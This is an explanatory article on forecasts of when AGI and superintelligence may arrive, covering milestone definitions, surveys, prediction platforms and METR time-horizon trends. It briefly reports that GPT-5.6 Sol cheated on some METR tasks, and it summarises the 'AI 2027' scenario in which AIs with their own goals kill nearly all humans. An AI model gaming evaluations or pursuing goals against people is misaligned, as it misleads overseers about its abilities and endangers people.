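# When superintelligence might arrive, and the case for building it as soon as possible but safely

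## What a forecast of AGI or superintelligence says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build both, and researchers, forecasters and the heads of those companies publish estimates of when someone will succeed. The estimates range from next year to the second half of the century, and one person's forecast often spans that whole range. These estimates inform a dispute over how fast to develop AI, in which many people who build or study it think superintelligence should come as soon as possible, provided it is safe.

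Researchers call such an estimate a *timeline*. To make a usable one, a forecaster has to name an event, give the probability that it will have happened by each date, and state the assumptions, such as no government stepping in to slow the work. Headlines tend to give only the date.

### Which milestone

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, lists eight related definitions. One, drawn from psychometrics, compares machines with a well-educated adult across ten domains of intelligence, such as memory and reasoning. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Another, "transformative AI", is defined only by its effects, which must be at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The review mostly uses the definition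 given above, which is close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter.

Forecasters who want to give a date need a more precise definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses finer steps in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), including the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

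| Milestone | Range of work | Standard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Most economically valuable intellectual work | At least as good as people |
| SAR | AI research and development only | Preferable to the best human team working without AI |
| TED-AI | Virtually all intellectual tasks | At least as good as the top human experts |
| HLMI | Every task, manual work included | Better and cheaper than human workers |
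| Superintelligence | Virtually all intellectual tasks | Far better than the best humans |

The rows run only roughly from easier to harder. A SAR has to excel in a single field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the test that a company with a SAR would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human team with no AI. Such a system might be poor at law or radiology, while an AGI might be a decent all-round office worker without being a great scientist, so either could come first.

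HLMI doesn't fit well on the ladder because it demands more than TED-AI in some ways and less in others. "Every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, so a TED-AI without robots to direct would not qualify. Grace and colleagues left out only those aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. The machine must also cost less than the worker. But HLMI's intellectual standard is lower, since the machine has to beat human workers, not the top expert in each field.

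The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligence as a system that is better than the best human in virtually every field, by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional in that field. Nobody can measure this, but the definition does exclude a system that only narrowly beats the best humans.

We can't infer the time between steps from their order of difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the later steps to follow a SAR quickly, because a company that has one can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this link, because they expect the need for data from fields outside AI research to slow progress. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from a SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls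 until more computing power arrives.

Writers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. The AI Futures Project has used "AGI" in its charts to mean TED-AI, Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence, and Mowshowitz applies "superintelligence" even to a SAR. In an older survey, Müller and Bostrom used a weaker definition of HLMI, which requires only that machines carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host asked Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, why he and his co-authors had expected superhuman AI so soon. Lifland first asked what the host meant by superhuman AI, explaining that the answer changes somewhat with the milestone.

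### Which stage

Two forecasters who agree on the milestone can still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, where even a careful test may not settle whether the system has the capability. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

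Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may agree about the technology, and both may be right.

The gap can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The gap will probably be shorter for AI, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment.

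A single scenario can therefore yield several dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail, with two endings. In the darker ending, AIs doing AI research produce superintelligence in 2027, robots start building robots in 2028, and AIs with goals of their own kill nearly all humans in 2030. Mowshowitz lists other events that people date, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which could pass well before anyone noticed.

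Stages do not explain every gap, though. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when labor would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was nearly seventy years later than the one for HLMI. For both milestones, respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption." That instruction excluded economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues say full automation needs in addition to capability and which would otherwise account for the delay. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers were so far apart.

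### Reading the probabilities

A full timeline is a rising curve that shows, for each date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Forecasters usually quote three points on it. The 10th percentile is the date by which they give the milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which they think it is as likely as not to arrive, and the 90th percentile is the date by which they give it a 90 percent chance.

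In December 2025, for example, Lifland forecast when AI would be able to replace an AI company's entire programming staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder that is easier to reach than SAR. Lifland gave a 10% chance that this would happen by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. These dates are the forecast's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 50th percentile is five years after the 10th, and the 90th is more than fifty years after the 50th.

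Most AGI forecasts have this lopsided shape because the milestone can't arrive earlier than now, but a shortage of data, chips or ideas could delay it by almost any amount. Lifland had moved his median about a year and a half later than his model's output, mostly to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model.

When a forecast has a long late tail, the single most likely year, or *mode*, comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first year from now, 20 percent in the second, 12 percent in the third, 8 percent in the fourth, and then 1 percent a year for fifty years. The mode is the second year, the median is the end of the fourth, and the mean falls around the sixteenth because of the tail. The forecaster can truthfully call the second year the most likely one while giving a 70 percent chance that the milestone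 arrives later.

*AI 2027* ran into exactly this trouble. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note: 2027 had been their modal year at the time of publication, and their medians were "somewhat longer". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By then several newspapers, the Guardian among them, had compared the old mode with the group's new, later medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. Some had also taken Lifland's settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view. Compared like with like, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a real delay but a smaller one than from 2027. (Both have since moved to earlier dates.)

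Lifland told AXRP that the year in the title of AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The median had become later by publication, he said, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

Lifland raised another problem with following the most likely course. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

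### One forecaster's doubt and several forecasters' disagreement

A wide range of dates can mean that each forecaster is unsure, or that the forecasters are confident in different dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate forecasts for when the Automated Coder would arrive. They have since revised their views, but the figures show both uncertainty within each forecast and disagreement between forecasters.

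| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians are a little over two years apart, much less than the 43 years between Lifland's own 10th and 90th percentiles. All three forecasters thought the milestone might come within a year. They disagreed mainly about how late it might plausibly come, and their estimates of that, in the right-hand column, differ by four decades.

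Surveys combine each respondent's uncertainty with the disagreement among respondents. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half certain of 2060, the average would show an even chance by any date in between, though none of them believed that. The narrow band around the average curve can also mislead, because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their opinions had converged.

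### What the forecast takes for granted

An unconditional forecast gives the chance that something will happen, allowing for any lawsuits, slumps or treaties that may affect it. A conditional forecast gives the chance on some assumption. For example, the HLMI question in Grace and colleagues' survey assumed that science would continue "without major negative disruption". In 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters found that they had not been clear about which kind they were making. Their documentation implied that they allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of them had been assuming no such delays. Since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they have forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing at the odds of various slowdowns.

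Assuming that nobody slows down AI development can change a forecast's date by a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down and a 10 percent chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25 percent. The overall chance of the milestone arriving by then is (0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 10), or 47.5 percent. The forecaster's median date is therefore after 2028, but it would be 2028 or earlier if the forecast assumed no slowdown, with the same view of the technology.

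The conditional figure is often more useful for deciding what to do. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official who is told only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. A forecast that already factors in a possible slowdown has a further drawback for people deciding whether to slow down, since it is reassuring partly because it assumes they might.

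Lifland and colleagues argue that if a SAR is coming in 2027, and companies are not on track to make it pursue the goals they intend, then it is urgent to pause AI development or limit its pace now. Someone who shares all their fears but expects a SAR in 2050 would expect two more decades for safety work, and would have much less reason to slow AI development this year.

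## How researchers and forecasters state the range

### Remarks in public

Most people hear about AGI timelines from interviews, where speakers rarely give a full set of probabilities and often leave AGI undefined. A useful test of such a claim is to ask what would prove it wrong.

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that nobody could rule out superintelligence arriving within a year or two. This implies little more than a probability above zero, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 40 percent could both agree with it. The remark contradicts people who are certain that superintelligence is decades away, but no arrival date could prove it false.

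The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) goes to the other extreme with a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The report is an annual review of the AI industry, and the forecast appeared in its October 2026 edition. Most of the eight other forecasts describe something an outsider could check, such as Visa or Mastercard adopting a dispute rule for purchases made by AI agents. This one doesn't define AGI or give a probability, and it isn't clear whether AGI has to arrive by the end of 2027 or by the day that year when the report's staff grade the forecast. The staff have counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of their own forecasts since 2018. They gave a partial hit to a vaguely worded 2018 forecast that deep learning would "dominate the discussion", and noted that they weren't sure how to evaluate it.

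Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in an October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI could appear by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports his rough definition of AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. One article says AGI *could* appear by then, while the other says Hassabis *expects* it. The difference matters because only the expectation would prove wrong if AGI arrived later.

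In June 2026 Hassabis had estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, give or take a year, according to InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026). That range, 2029 to 2031, overlaps with his October range of 2028 to 2029 only in 2029. In four months his estimate had evidently moved by more than the one-year margin he gave in June.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists similar forecasts made in 2024 and 2025: 2026–2027 from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2027–2029 from Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2028–2030 from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 2029 from Elon Musk. Amodei's range ends in about a year. The list gives no probabilities or common definition, so a reader can't tell whether "2027–2029" means that Altman was nearly sure of those years or only thought them the most likely.

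*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives some weight to the forecasts of AI company heads, because they see models before anyone else does and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also have money to raise, and their past forecasts have been too optimistic. The charity guesses that progress will be slower than the company heads expect, but maybe only by a few years.

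Sceptics make dated predictions too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the claims made for language models, opened *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* with "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." In the same piece, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. His new forecast rules out AGI before 2028, so it contradicts the one in the State of AI Report but is compatible with Hassabis's range, which begins in 2028.

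### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, researchers ask everyone the same question and request probabilities, so readers don't have to guess how confident the respondents were. The results still depend on how the researchers word the question and combine the answers.

An early example is Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, based on answers from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI, on the survey's own weaker definition, had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or "never". For the 50 percent mark, the median answer was 2040, but the average was 2081 because a few people had picked years centuries or millennia away. The gap was wider at the 90 percent mark, where one group of respondents had a median of 2080 and an average of 2247. Researchers therefore seldom report a plain average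 of the dates.

Grace and colleagues have published three rounds of a larger survey, in which they use the stricter definition of HLMI and also ask about the full automation of labor.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance that all occupations are automatable by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fifteen months or so, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed by only one year on average. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, it is odd that respondents expected HLMI so much sooner when their forecasts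 for the tasks leading to it had barely changed.

The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. That is roughly Bostrom's remark with a number attached.

Grace and colleagues worded each timing question in two ways. They asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. Logically these are the same question. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers and found that the typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within forty.

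The gap was much the same after Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, with one wording putting HLMI 17 years from the survey and the other 34. That 17-year gap is slightly larger than the ten to fifteen years Sarma and colleagues give as the usual effect of wording, and it is also larger than the thirteen-year shift between rounds. Wording doesn't explain the shift, though, because both rounds used both wordings. Even the wording that produced later dates in 2023 put HLMI earlier than the two wordings combined had in 2022.

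The forecast also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski took the median respondent's probability for each year, rather than averaging the respondents' curves, and merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The 2023 survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the merger and very low confidence that the median is better than the average, so there is no particular reason to prefer 2073 to the other two dates.

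He is firmer about how to present the results. In a single sentence, he would give the 20 percent and 80 percent dates and leave out the midpoint. If there were room for a second sentence, he would add how much the experts disagreed. In his merged figures, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its sample as representative of the field. She and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent replied, which Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ* is normal or good for a survey of this size. The known imbalances are small. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied somewhat less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so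 a perfectly representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Grace is more critical of the forecasts themselves, because the experts' answers change with the wording of the questions and differ so much that most must be far from correct.

The survey is also getting old. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 round as the latest large one. The 2047 date comes from that 2023 round, conducted seven months after GPT-4 was released, though writers often quote it as the current view of AI experts.

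### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more up to date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 339 experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute sends them new questions each month. The institute also asks members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, it can distinguish changes in their views from changes in who replied.

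The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor would.

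This standard is higher than the ordinary meaning of AGI and in most respects lower than HLMI. The system doesn't have to do physical work such as wiring houses, it may fail at a tenth of each job, and it may cost more than a human worker. But it has to be on sale and outperform very good professionals.

The institute asked experts for the probability that AGI will exist before 2100 and the likely year if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the median answers were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.

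A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would leave out the assumption. To remove it, multiply each conditional chance by 80 percent.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50 percent when their conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. That is halfway between their conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is around 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance is about 40 percent by 2047 and their overall median is some years later.

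These conversions are rough, because the median of one set of answers times the median of another need not be the median of the products. In a panel of three, for example, Ann might be 95 percent sure that AGI will come this century but give it only a 20 percent chance of coming by 2050 if it does. Bob's figures might be 80 and 90 percent, and Carla's 30 and 50 percent. The medians, 80 and 50 percent, multiply to 40 percent. But the three people's overall chances for 2050 are 19, 72 and 15 percent, with a median of 19 percent. Other answers could produce an error in the opposite direction. Calculating the error in the late-2050s estimate would require the individual answers.

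No official record shows when AGI exists, so the institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panelists will *agree* that it does. That gives the question a clear answer, but it adds a delay of unknown length. A company might have a qualifying system in 2045, sell it from 2046 and convince most of the panel in 2049. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive product convinced its members before it met the definition. The panel's membership will also presumably have mostly changed by 2065.

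The delay may help explain why LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a later date for a mostly easier milestone than AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Other possible reasons are that LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, and that the HLMI question assumed science would continue without disruption.

Asking panelists to predict the panel's answers has caused confusion before. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, pick each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and readers objected that the question had not asked for that. A panelist who thinks rapid progress is possible but unlikely might answer 23 percent, meaning a 23 percent chance that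 the whole panel will pick "rapid". Another might give the same answer because they are certain that the panel will disagree, with just under a quarter picking "rapid".

The institute accepted the point and corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that respondents had no option slower than the slow scenario, and that even this one included a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute replied that respondents were choosing the *closest* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to say so when reporting the results.

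The 2026 question on AGI avoids the most serious part of this problem. It asks for the chance that a majority of the panel will agree, so the 80 percent figure is the probability of a yes-or-no event. That figure still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel's judgment.

LEAP also asks how large AI's impact will be by 2040, a question that needs no definition of AGI. Respondents use a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent probability to an impact on the level of electricity, a "technology of the century", 24 percent to the level of agriculture and 11 percent to the level of the rise of humans, leaving about 30 percent for something smaller. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Most individuals moved by no more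 than one level.

### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and earn a score for accuracy. Its main AGI question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was about 2070 in 2020. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) puts the median at 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026, the combined forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

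To count, a single system must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to tell it from a person, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well on a broad set of exam questions, and solve programming problems like those employers set in interviews.

80,000 Hours finds this definition both too strict and too lenient. A system might do most remote office work and still fail on the model car. Another might pass all four tests but be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The words "publicly announce" also exclude any system that a company keeps to itself, however capable.

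Every forecasting platform needs a rule that somebody can apply to decide whether AGI has arrived, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates earlier. Turning "AGI" into a list of tests leaves out whatever is hard to test, and the narrower definition is easier to meet.

Forecasts depend on who makes them as much as on the definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI used Metaculus's definition and gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records who follow AI closely, used the same definition and gave about 28 percent by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which surely explains part of the difference. But people who choose to spend their time forecasting AI probably took it more seriously than most to begin with, and 80,000 Hours sees the same selection effect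 among Metaculus users.

Betting real money gives people a reason to forecast carefully, but prediction markets work badly for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived, and a safe investment earns 4 percent a year. A dollar fourteen years from now is worth about 58 cents today, so even a trader who was certain of AGI would pay no more than that unless the market paid interest on the money bet. A price of 58 cents would look like a 58 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on such distant questions, which makes the price easy to manipulate, and that some traders have stakes in AI companies and might profit from manipulating it.

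Here are the estimates side by side. The LEAP figures are the overall ones, after the conversion, and the first is a linear interpolation between the published points.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Announced system passes four tests | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI is feasible | about 2032 | 2047 |
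| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 2042 | late 2050s |

The rows describe three different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Metaculus users' dates for a 25% and a 50% chance are within four years of each other, while the other two groups' dates are about fifteen years apart.

### When a wide range is worth having

The LEAP experts' range is very wide, but it still conflicts with some views. Overall, they put the chance that most of the panel will recognize AGI by 2039 at 20 percent, so anyone who is confident of AGI by 2028 has to disagree with them. A range of "somewhere between two and fifty years" without probabilities commits the speaker to almost nothing, because it would fit nearly any outcome that people seriously expect.

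The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 will score 0.04 if AGI has not arrived by then and 0.64 if it has. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so forecasting 20 percent risks a much worse score for the chance of a somewhat better one. Sometimes 50 percent is the honest answer, but a forecaster who gives it to every question will always score 0.25.

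Verbal forecasts can't be scored until someone turns them into numbers. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes one method, in which readers estimate the probability that a text implies and the researchers score that estimate. The paper applies the method to fourteen documents on politics. If a forecaster writes "AGI 2027" without stating a probability, one reader might infer 60 percent and another 95, and if 2027 passes without AGI, the second estimate will score much worse.

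*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the probabilities to the coarseness of ordinary phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely" made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters had known more than those phrases could express. Those questions had answers within months or a few years, and nobody can yet run the same test on AGI forecasts, so the case for precise numbers is weaker here. Still, the result counts against assuming that a vague statement is more honest than a precise number when nobody knows much.

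Waiting to see whether AGI arrives will also help distinguish between forecasts with wide ranges, but slowly. Suppose that the Metaculus and LEAP questions were about the same event, that Metaculus gives it a 50 percent chance by the end of 2033 and LEAP a 10 percent chance, and that an observer today trusts the two equally. If seven more years pass and 2033 ends without AGI, the observer should trust LEAP's forecast only somewhat more, at 64 percent to 36. If AGI has arrived by then, that would be strong evidence for Metaculus, and the observer should favor its forecast by 83 percent to 17.

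Forecasters who want an answer sooner ask about nearer events. In the same 2026 wave, the institute asked LEAP about a benchmark run by METR, an independent evaluator. It measures the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

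## Forecasts built from measured AI progress

Some forecasters start from measurements of AI systems instead of asking experts for dates. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what value would correspond to a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that value. Each step involves judgment, and different choices can move the date by years.

### Time horizons

These forecasts most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers or security specialists to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI six times. The AI succeeds less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling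 curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which LEAP's panelists were asked to forecast, comes from the same curve and is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI may still fail at some tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

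To get a date from this, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that the milestone requires. Take the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026, and suppose that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times as long, which takes a little over nine doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon gets there in June 2029. Other plausible settings give other dates:

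| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| Three working years | End of 2029 | May 2031 |

Kokotajlo made both of these changes in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster trend. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Together, these changes make the date in the table almost two years earlier. His own median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, earlier than any date in the table, because his model also lets progress speed up.

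The required horizon is the weakest of the three numbers. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably for 50 percent success. The same models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

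Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR's earlier set had 228 tasks, and only five of them took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR therefore warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks. In June 2026 METR also could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At four months per doubling, the lowest and highest figures are about a year and a half of progress apart.

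Other errors matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short but would move a forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time, which matters more, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

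Doublings of the AI time horizon are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth could also be unusually easy or hard at task lengths that nobody has tested.

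METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and an automatic check at the end. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company researcher who knows the code would finish the same work sooner. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about twenty months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, and at that rate the delay would be longer.

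### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmarks of public models don't cover what companies haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at unreleased work. It examined whether AI was already speeding up AI development.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the estimate from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased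 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

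METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" 80 percent, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

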